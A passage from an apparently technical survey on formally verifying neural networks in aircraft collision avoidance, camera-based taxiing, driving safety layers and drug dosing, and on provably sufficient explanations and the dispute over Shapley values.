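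By contrast, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe within stated limits on how the aircraft move. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. The two results are compatible. Bak and Tran also used their method to prove the rounded system safe with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, and the proof took about a minute.

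#### Correcting the network with a table

Developers can also correct a network's known errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran networks for two simplified collision-avoidance systems on every grid point in the original tables. They stored the points where a network disagreed with the original table in an extra table, which overrides the network. The best networks got at least 97% of the points right, so the extra table could be small. Together, the network and the extra table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

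This guarantees agreement with the table at the grid points, but the table itself could still give bad advice. The guarantee covers every input if the software rounds each one to the nearest grid point, as the original system did, but most inputs fall outside it if the software passes unrounded values to the network. An earlier version avoided this gap by using verifiers to check whole boxes of inputs rather than points.

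The task may not need a network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) convert the tables into a compact graph of yes-or-no questions that preserves every decision exactly. Checking a property of the graph is also much simpler than checking a network. If the graph fits into the aircraft's memory, there is little reason to accept a network's approximation errors.

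### Present limits of closed-loop proofs

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools, has a category for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that four tools attempted 12 problems.

One problem uses networks that give a pilot advisories to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps. The pilot has some choice in how strongly to respond to an advisory, so the tools checked both a mid-range response and the permitted response that brings the two aircraft closest together.

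| Initial descent, feet per second | Middling response | Worst permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends entirely on the pilot. At 25.5, no network could have passed. The hardest upward acceleration that the problem allows is a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and pulls up this hard at once, its height above the intruder after two seconds is

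129 − 25.5 × 2 + ½ × 10.73 × 2² ≈ 99.5 feet

This breaks the 100-foot rule, even though the aircraft would not meet horizontally for another 23 seconds. The "violated" result is correct, but it occurs because the requirement was impossible to meet, not because the network's advice was bad.

The cruise-control result is more reassuring. A car follows another at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind, and the car in front brakes at up to 2 metres per second squared. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total at the initial speed. All four tools proved in under four seconds that it does. The proof assumes that the following car knows the gap and both speeds exactly, and braking in an emergency stop would be several times harder.

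None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. The results hardly changed from 2025, when the tools were tested on the same 12 problems. A spacecraft docking problem remains unsolved. For a small four-rotor drone, one tool took 33 seconds and another took 58 minutes, while a third succeeded only with the range of starting values narrowed to a hundredth of its width in six dimensions.

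The result can also depend on how the tool models time. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within the required angles when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool assumes that the network updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network failed. A proof for a real device therefore has to use the device's own timing.

The way a system is trained can make proofs about it much easier. In a robot-navigation problem, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

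### Networks that replace a slow calculation

Some aircraft networks replace a simulation program that is too large or slow to run on board, and developers can sometimes prove that any error is on the safe side. *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, a 2021 paper, presents a network trained to replace an aircraft simulation that has six inputs and one output. The network never returns a lower value than the simulation. The aircraft takes a certain action only if this value is below a threshold, so it may act less often than it would with the simulation, but never when the simulation's value would have ruled the action out.

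Braking distance suits this approach because underestimating it may cause the aircraft to run off the end of the runway, whereas overestimating it may only lead the pilot to divert to another runway unnecessarily.

A proof can use the fact that a faster aircraft needs at least as much runway. Suppose the simulation gives 1,500 metres at a landing speed of 60 metres per second and 1,700 metres at 65. If the network's estimate also never falls as speed rises, and is at least 1,700 metres at 60, the network cannot underestimate anywhere between the two speeds. It then overestimates by at least 200 metres at 60, which a finer grid of speeds would reduce.

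*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial given at Airbus, uses such networks as its running example. It covers methods that bound a network's outputs, as in the previous section, and "hypersafety" properties, which compare several runs of the network, such as the rule that more speed never shortens the estimated distance. The tutorial's abstract describes methods but does not report a certified network. A proof that a network never estimates a shorter distance than a simulation does would not show that the simulation is accurate for a wet runway or worn brakes.

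### When the input is a picture

The networks above take measurements as inputs, so a specification can give a range for each one. A camera image is a grid of pixel values, and nobody can write down exactly which grids show a pedestrian. Bollig raised the same problem using pictures of dogs. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image with a car five metres ahead. The pixels depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

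Researchers have worked on this problem using TaxiNet, a network for steering an aircraft on the ground. Its camera sits on the right wing of a Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A handwritten rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

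#### A second network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind Reluplex, replaced the camera with a second network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained this generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible, and produces an 8 × 16 pixel image, the size TaxiNet uses. The combined network takes these four numbers and produces position estimates, so a verifier doesn't have to describe the set of all runway pictures.

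The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause. The team used these angles to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next, then repeated the process. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft moves to a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards.

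Staying on the runway is much easier than meeting Boeing's requirement, because the edge is 10 metres from the centreline. The proof also holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. The team trained the generator on pictures from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway and left other weather and times of day for later work. They also narrowed the ranges of the two extra numbers, because the generator produced flawed pictures at the extremes.

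To check the generator's coverage, the researchers measured the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator could produce, and most were close. But TaxiNet could still respond differently to two similar pictures, so a proof about the generated pictures doesn't automatically apply to the real pictures near them. Extending it to those would also require a proof that TaxiNet is robust around the generated pictures.

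#### Better bounds and better cameras

The method of Katz, Corso and colleagues also overestimates where the aircraft can go. It bounds the steering angle for a whole cell, then pairs every angle within those bounds with every position in the cell, including pairs that cannot occur. The same kind of error made interval arithmetic fail on the two-neuron network in the previous section. Cai and colleagues reduced the overestimate by joining several steps of steering and movement into one large network and analysing them together. In the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs.

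They also analysed a car with an emergency braking system, but left 38% of its possible states undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all of them in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, using the same generator. For a version with colour images, they settled over 80% of the states with a new generator. These figures include states from which the car proved unsafe, so they measure how many states the method could settle rather than how safe the car is.

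The extra inputs to the older generators had no clear physical meaning. In the new generator, they are physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of light levels, which a certifier can compare with the conditions on a real road. The new generator still learned from simulated images, so someone has to check how well those images match a real camera's.

#### Assuming a limit on the error

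*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes that the position and heading estimates are never wrong by more than a stated amount, and checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway under the worst such errors. This avoids the need to model pictures. One controller failed because it reacted too strongly to its estimated distance from the centreline, and steered the aircraft off the runway when that estimate was wrong. The analysis helps a developer choose a better steering rule, but the limit on the errors has to come from tests of the network on real pictures.

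Sampling gives a weaker guarantee with much less work. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to TaxiNet's pictures and tested whether an aircraft starting 5 metres off the centreline would be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most β that the estimate is further off, this kind of test needs

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is 381. The aircraft did not meet the target with the required 90% probability. Had it passed, up to one run in ten could still have failed, and the result would have applied only to that kind of noise.

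Landing is harder than taxiing, and the images in verification studies are again tiny. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) used 16 × 16 pixel images. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of camera-based landing typically rely on private data or a single simulator, which makes it hard for others to judge how widely the results apply.

### Robustness proofs for road signs and scans

Proofs about classifiers of road signs and medical images usually establish local robustness, which the previous section defined. A proof might show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% cannot make the classifier label an image of a stop sign as a speed limit. This rules out a type of attack that adds a pattern too faint for people to see, and it also covers small amounts of camera noise.

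The proof doesn't cover a sticker on the sign, because a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 2%. It also doesn't cover heavy rain, a bent sign or a view from another angle. Developers can sometimes describe one of these changes with a formula, such as a rotation of up to five degrees, and prove robustness to that as well, but they have to think of each change first. The proof also doesn't cover finding the sign in the road scene, which a car has to do before it can classify the sign.

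A robust classifier can still be wrong, so a hospital should ask for the share of test scans on which the classifier is both correct and provably robust. That figure is reliable only if the labels are correct and the test scans resemble the hospital's own.

In medicine, too much robustness can be harmful. Suppose a faint tumour makes the tissue at most 1.5% brighter. If a classifier has been proved robust to changes of up to 2% around the healthy version of the scan, it must label the scan with the tumour as healthy too, and so will miss the tumour. Developers therefore need a radiologist to help set the limit, and one limit may not suit every kind of disease.

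### Proving a simpler layer around the network

A developer who cannot verify a large network can put a simpler program between it and the brakes, the steering or the pump. The program blocks or replaces any action the network outputs that breaks a rule. The proof then covers only the rule and the program, so it stays valid when the developer retrains the network. This matters most for systems with billions of parameters, like Alpamayo.

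#### Safe distances between cars

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which engineers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of such rules for cars. One gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The distance has to be at least

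d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking, and B is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

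Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 79 metres. If the rear car is certain to brake as hard as the front one, so that b is also 8, the distance falls to 19 metres. The mathematics is correct in both cases, so the rule's safety depends on who chooses the numbers and whether they hold on an icy road. The 52 metres in the cruise-control problem would be enough under the second assumptions but not the first.

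Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car following its rules never causes a collision, though another driver may still hit the car. The rules depend on correct distances and speeds, and the program cannot apply them to a pedestrian the car's sensors miss.

#### Checking a planned path

In a more general method, a program checks each path before the car follows it. The program works out everywhere other road users could be during the next few seconds. For example, a pedestrian who can move at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres after 3 seconds. The program accepts the path only if the car avoids all these places and can come to a safe stop at the end. If it rejects the path, the car makes the stop planned at the end of the last accepted path. Provided that the car starts with a stopping manoeuvre that has passed the check, it will always have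 one.

Such a check could have prevented the simulated crashes in which false text led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit a pedestrian, because the program would not have used the text. But it would have needed its own reliable way to detect the pedestrian. The check also assumes that people stay within the stated speeds. Assuming higher speed limits for people covers more behaviour but makes the car stop more often, and the car might hardly move in a crowded street.

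#### Run-time monitors

A monitor checks a system during operation and hands control to a simpler backup when something seems wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this idea to landing. According to *LARD 2.0*, the landing system estimates the uncertainty of its own measurements and adapts a check from satellite navigation, which raises an alarm when redundant measurements disagree by more than their uncertainties allow. The check can miss an error that affects all the measurements in the same way, such as an old runway marking that shifts every estimate.

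A monitor provides a guarantee only if the backup has enough time to act. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with its heading 10 degrees off drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second. If the monitor raises an alarm when the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline, it will reach the edge in about 2.3 seconds unless something corrects its course. The alarm, the switch to the backup and the correction all have to fit into that time. The monitor also needs a separate source for the aircraft's position, such as satellite navigation, because an error in TaxiNet's estimate would otherwise also stop the monitor from detecting the danger.

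#### Limits on drug doses

A simple layer of this kind suits insulin pumps. The program tracks how much insulin is still active in the body and reduces any dose that would take the total above a limit. If the limit is 5 units, 3 are still active and the network outputs a dose of 4, the pump delivers 2. Active insulin only falls between doses, so the total can never exceed 5 units, whatever dose the network outputs.

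This proof assumes that the pump delivers the dose the program commands and that the program has a record of any insulin the patient injects by hand. The limit also has to suit the patient that day, since exercise can make a normal dose dangerous. A maximum dose does not protect a patient who gets too little insulin. Work on monitoring these devices dates back to at least 2015. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) cites work from that year on run-time verification for an artificial pancreas, and *GlucOS* (2024) cites a 2021 insulin system that uses verification monitors.

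Researchers have verified the dosing network itself for the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. *Vancomycert* (2026) trains a network on artificial examples of doctors' dosing decisions, then proves a property of the network that implies the drug level never exceeds a safe maximum, however long the treatment lasts.

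A simplified model shows how a property of one dose can cover unlimited time. Let c be the drug concentration just before a dose, u(c) the dose that the network chooses, V the volume in which the drug spreads, and C the maximum concentration. A fraction k of the drug remains when the next dose is due. A verifier has to prove that

c + u(c)/V ≤ C for every c between 0 and kC

If this holds, a dose never takes the concentration above C. The concentration then falls to at most kC before the next dose, so the property applies to that dose too and, by induction, to every later one.

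The proof depends on having accurate numbers for the patient. Suppose C is 40 mg per litre, V is 50 litres and c is 15 mg per litre. The largest safe dose is then (40 − 15) × 50 = 1,250 mg. If the patient's true volume is only 35 litres, the same dose raises the concentration to about 51 mg per litre, well above the limit. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail, more of the drug remains between doses, and c may rise above kC, outside the range that the proof covers. A doctor would still have to measure drug levels and update the model. The property also doesn't guarantee effective treatment, because a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it.

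Drug levels change continuously in the body, so a full proof has to cover both the network and the way the body processes the drug. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) does this for a drug-dosing network with five inputs. A neural-network verifier handles the network, and an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, handles the equations for the drug. This reduces the risk of a mistake in joining the two parts, such as using milligrams in one and grams in the other. The proof does not show that the equations describe a particular patient, which is a medical question.

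## Can an explanation itself be proved correct?

A verifier can prove that certain features of an input are enough to determine a model's decision, provided the other features vary only within a stated limit. The list of sufficient features is then an explanation of the decision. The proof shows that this explanation is faithful to the model, but only in the sense that the listed features suffice within that limit.

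### Sufficient explanations

Suppose a classifier flags pneumonia on an X-ray. A verifier proves that the label can't change as long as the pixels of the left lung keep their values, even if every other pixel becomes up to 5% brighter or darker. Those pixels are then a sufficient explanation of the label, which logicians call an abductive explanation, and the proof makes it a verified explanation.

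For a classifier f that returns a label, an input x and a limit ε, a set of features E is sufficient if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in E, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i outside E

This is local robustness with some features held fixed, so the same verifiers can check it. The set of all features is always sufficient, because nothing can then vary, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if anyone removes a single feature:

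E is sufficient, and for every i in E, the set E without i is not

A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features, in which features 2 and 3 together form a minimal explanation and so does feature 1 alone.

If the classifier is locally robust around x, no change within ε can alter the label, so the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no features.

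### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free the next feature, so that it and all the features freed earlier can vary by up to ε.
3. Ask a verifier whether the label can now change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
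5. Return to step 2 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

The explanation is sufficient because the last successful proof covers all the freed features together. It is also minimal, because the algorithm kept a feature only when there was a counterexample that changed just that feature and features already freed. Freed features stay free, so removing the kept feature from the explanation would allow that counterexample.

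The algorithm needs one query per feature, and each query may take exponential time. Even a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels needs 1,024 queries.

### What a timeout does to the explanation

De Palma and colleagues give a small example, a network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements of cells. The algorithm tries to free the measurements in order, letting each freed one vary by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that measurements 1 to 5 can all vary together without changing the label. It finds a counterexample when measurement 6 varies too, so 6 stays fixed. The verifier runs out of time on measurement 7.

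The standard algorithm has to keep measurement 7 because the verifier has not proved that freeing it is safe. It then frees measurement 8 and keeps 9 after another timeout. The resulting explanation, measurements 6, 7 and 9, is sufficient, but the verifier found a counterexample only for measurement 6. Measurements 7 and 9 may be included only because the verifier timed out.

De Palma and colleagues propose sorting the features into three groups instead: invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary without changing the label; counterfactuals, for which it has found a change of label; and unknowns, on which it ran out of time. Their method also leaves the unknowns free in later queries, so the search for counterexamples can vary more features. In the example, it finds a counterexample for both 8 and 9.

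| Measurement | Standard algorithm | Three-way sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Freed | Invariant |
| 6 | Kept: counterexample | Counterfactual |
| 7 | Kept: timeout | Unknown |
| 8 | Freed | Counterfactual |
| 9 | Kept: timeout | Counterfactual |

The new explanation has four measurements instead of three, but a reader can see which one is in doubt. De Palma and colleagues regard the counterfactuals as the more important features. That is debatable for measurement 8, because the standard run proved that 8 cannot change the label as long as 6, 7 and 9 stay fixed. It can change the label only in combination with 7, which the new method marks as less important. Both results for 8 are correct, because the two runs allowed different features to vary.

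### Larger networks

VeriX, a 2023 method, applied the deletion approach to image classifiers, and its successor VeriX+ tests features in batches. According to De Palma and colleagues, methods like these can find minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. On larger networks, they still produce sufficient explanations, but these may include features that aren't needed. Since 2025, researchers have tried several ways to overcome this limit.

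One approach is to shrink the network by merging similar neurons, as in the work on checkable proofs described earlier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, prove that any set of features sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse doesn't hold, so their method undoes some of the merging whenever the merging makes a proof fail.

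A three-feature network that scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46 illustrates this. Fixing the third feature alone is enough to keep class 2 ahead. With all three hidden neurons merged, the scores could lie between 4 and 28 for class 1 and between 17 and 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. With only two neurons merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds on a network that is still smaller than the original. On handwritten digits with a limit of 100 seconds per image, this approach left an average of 204 of the 784 pixels in the explanation, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm.

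FAVEX, the method of De Palma and colleagues, makes fewer queries and needs less computation for each. It first tries to free all the features at once, and halves the group each time this fails. Once it has narrowed a failure down to a single feature, it goes through the rest one by one, because large groups rarely succeed after that point. It can also reuse the case splits from the previous query. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the label last time and varies only the newly freed features. This last step accounts for much of the gain on small networks.

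They also tried networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, explaining a handwritten digit under the standard definition took about four hours and turned up no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanation was there only because a query had timed out. With the three-way sorting, the average time fell to 74 minutes, and 207 of the 457 pixels in the explanation had a counterexample. These averages come from only three images.

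#### Freeing many features with one calculation

FAME, from researchers at Airbus and elsewhere, avoids choosing an order in advance. The difficulty is that two features may each be safe to free alone but not together, as with the two inputs of the max function in an earlier section. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore use bound propagation to work out a worst case for the whole group. For each rival label i, the group A is safe to free if

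bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, summing over every feature j in A

Here −bᵢ is the margin rival i has to make up, and cᵢⱼ is the most feature j can contribute to closing it. In one of the paper's examples, the margins are 10 for the first rival and 20 for the second.

| Feature | Most it can add for rival 1 | Most it can add for rival 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

FAME starts with the feature whose largest share of any rival's margin is smallest. This is feature 3, at 30%, followed by feature 1, at 40%. Together they add 5 for the first rival and 11 for the second, so both can safely be freed. Adding feature 2 would bring the first rival's total to 12, more than its margin of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

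The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary, so FAME first calculates them for regions in which only a limited number can change at once. It frees a group of pixels, recalculates the bounds and repeats. On a deeper photograph classifier, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, a single pass freed only 5.5 of 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated passes freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed after a final step that should only free more pixels, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if 476 is right, more than half of the image remains in the explanation.

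#### Models that make the proof cheap

A developer can also choose a model that is easier to explain. In a neural additive model, each feature goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A neural additive model scores each feature separately and adds the scores. Suppose it answers "yes" when the total is at least 0. Because the features don't interact, the worst case for a group of features that are allowed to vary is the sum of their separate worst cases. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find the smallest sufficient explanation, meaning the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer when their values are held fixed. On a general network, finding it can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

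For example, suppose the score is 11 and changes within ε to four features could lower it by at most 10, 4, 4 and 2. If the deletion algorithm frees the first feature first, the score can fall to 1. Freeing any other feature could then push it below 0, so the other three must stay fixed and form the explanation. If the algorithm frees the least harmful features first, it can free the last three, which together lower the score by at most 10, and the explanation contains only the first feature. Both explanations are minimal, but the second is the smallest possible. Once the features are sorted from least to most harmful, a binary search finds the cut-off, so doubling the number of features adds only about one query to the full model.

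The method was slower on a set of home-loan data, where it took 318 seconds on average. The deletion algorithm took 146 seconds with the features in their original order, but its explanations were nearly three times as long. The larger drawback is that an additive model cannot represent interactions between features, such as a drug that is dangerous only to patients with poor kidney function.

The table compares older and newer methods within each paper. Times cannot be compared between rows because the networks, limits and computers differ.

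| Newer method | Test | Older method's time | Newer method's time | Features in the explanation, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | The same |
| FAVEX | Traffic signs, 20 neurons | 518 s | 26 s | 352 and 352 |
| FAME | Traffic signs, convolutional network | 185 s | 7.4 s | 338 and 322 |
| Additive-model method | Breast cancer data | 635 s | 36 s | 16.6 and 4.0 |

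FAME's explanations in the table are smaller than the older method's, although FAME doesn't guarantee that they are minimal. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were slightly larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313 for the older method.

#### What the extra time buys

Sampling is much faster than proof. Anchors, a method from the team behind LIME, tests a set of features by randomly changing the others, and looks for a set that is nearly always sufficient to keep the prediction the same. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that Anchors took about half a second per handwritten digit, against two minutes for a proof. But a verifier confirmed only 25% of its explanations for digits as sufficient, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for photographs. Anchors is designed to find sets that are sufficient only with high probability, so the rejected explanations may still meet its own standard,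 but random testing often misses a change that would alter the prediction.

Sampling can also produce insufficient explanations for additive models, which developers usually interpret by plotting each feature's curve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Only 31% of the resulting explanations were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on another, because samples can miss a narrow dip in a curve that changes the decision.

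### The dispute over Shapley values

Sufficient explanations can contradict SHAP scores about which features matter. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that this makes Shapley values misleading. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Their definition lets features outside the explanation take any value, not just values within ε.

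Their main example has four features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The input to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the output is 0.

If features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1. All three are needed, because switching any one of them to 1 changes the output to 1. So these three features are the only minimal explanation, and feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while the other three have −0.120 each.

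Averaging over the orders in which the features could come in, as in the heart-disease example, gives feature 1 its score:

| How many of features 2, 3 and 4 are already fixed | Average output before fixing feature 1 | Average output after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has the same weight, so the value is (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 11/64, or about 0.172. Only the last row describes the actual input with the other features known, and in that row feature 1 makes no difference.

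#### How common is this?

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. Across all the functions' inputs, this happened in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature got the top score in about 0.16%.

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such functions exist for any larger number of features. They also give a minimum for how many there are, but this is a tiny share of all functions, and the share shrinks as the number of features grows. The theorem therefore shows that the problem can still occur in larger models, but not how often it occurs in trained ones.

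In practice most people use the SHAP software, which estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang found irrelevant features scoring above relevant ones in both the exact values and the estimates. The two also showed little or no correlation with each other in their experiments.

#### Replies and repairs

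The arithmetic is right, so the disagreement is about what a score should mean. A defender of Shapley values can reply that feature 1 strongly influences the function. Setting it to 1 forces the output to 0, so learning that it is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Huang and Marques-Silva object that, according to earlier work, any feature with "no influence on the prediction" should score 0. But the mathematical rule behind that claim covers only features that never affect the output, and feature 1 does affect it for other inputs.

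The critics' argument about how people read the scores is stronger. A physician who takes the largest score as the main reason for this patient's result would look at feature 1 first. But changing feature 1 alone would not change the result, and no minimal change that alters the result includes it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* presents its results as decisive against any use of Shapley values for explanation, which is a broader claim than the example supports. NeurIPS rejected that paper in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

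Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that the problem comes from averaging over sets of features that should not count. Huang and Marques-Silva cite earlier proposals to combine Shapley values with sufficient explanations. One simple fix keeps Shapley's rule for dividing a score among features but changes how sets of features are scored, so that a set scores 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't.

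An irrelevant feature then always scores 0, because any sufficient set that includes it also contains a minimal explanation without it, and so stays sufficient when the feature is removed. A relevant feature always scores above 0, because adding it makes at least one insufficient set sufficient. In the four-feature example, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. The repaired scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Computing them can also require a proof for every possible set of features, which is infeasible for a large network.

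### Limits of the guarantee

A verified explanation is guaranteed only for changes up to ε. The hypothetical pneumonia classifier that relies on a corner marker could pass a 2% brightness check, and its verified explanation would then contain no pixels at all. To expose the shortcut, the developer has to let the corner pixels vary enough to erase the marker.

Raising the limit ε can make the smallest possible explanation larger but never smaller, because a set of pixels that is sufficient for a large ε is also sufficient for a smaller one. With a larger limit, the explanation can also include a pixel that had little to do with the decision on the real scan, because some unrealistic pattern of noise involving that pixel would fool the network.

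The explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. De Palma and colleagues compared VeriX's ordering with one of their own on a small traffic-sign network, using the same images and the same ε. Every explanation was sufficient under both orderings, but the average size was 737 pixels with VeriX's and 352 with theirs.

The order in which an algorithm tries features can even hide a shortcut. Suppose a different classifier reports pneumonia if it detects either the marker or cloudy lungs, and a scan has both. Let ε be large enough to erase either one. An algorithm that tries the marker first will free it, because the cloudy lungs are enough to keep the label, and will then have to keep the lungs. The resulting explanation is proved and minimal, and a radiologist would find it sensible, but it leaves out the marker, which would cause a false alarm on a healthy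 patient.

Contrastive explanations avoid this problem by identifying what could change the label. Marques-Silva and Huang define one as a minimal set of features that can alter the decision when their values change and the rest stay fixed. In the X-ray example, the only such set is the marker and the lungs together, so the explanation includes the marker. They also cite a proof that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. A developer looking for shortcuts would therefore do better to search for several explanations of both kinds than to trust the first one.

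An explanation can also be too large to help a reader, as when it covers 457 of a digit's 784 pixels. De Palma and colleagues recognise this, and show a digit for which the standard explanation is too large to be meaningful, but the counterfactual pixels alone suggest how the digit could turn into another. This is an improvement in plausibility, judged by eye on selected images.

Proving an explanation correct doesn't show that the decision is right, and the same is true of proving local robustness. If a classifier mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia, the verified explanation may consist of the pixels in the shadow. A radiologist who looks at those pixels can still reject the diagnosis, but might also take "verified" to mean that the diagnosis is correct.

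*Explaining, Fast and Slow*, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* and the papers on FAVEX and FAME evaluate explanations mainly by size and computing time, and report no experiments with users. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that since the verifier guarantees fidelity, size is the only measure left for comparing explanations. This assumes that a smaller explanation is more useful, but 20 pixels scattered over a chest X-ray may be harder to interpret than 200 that outline one lung. An experiment could test whether verified explanations help radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. Three groups would see the same mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, one with verified explanations, one with ordinary heat maps and one with no explanations, and the researchers would count how many wrong diagnoses each group accepts.

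## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Researchers have tested heat maps and written explanations by giving people a mixture of right and wrong advice, explaining it to some of them but not to others, and comparing the results. The aim is appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence contradicts it.

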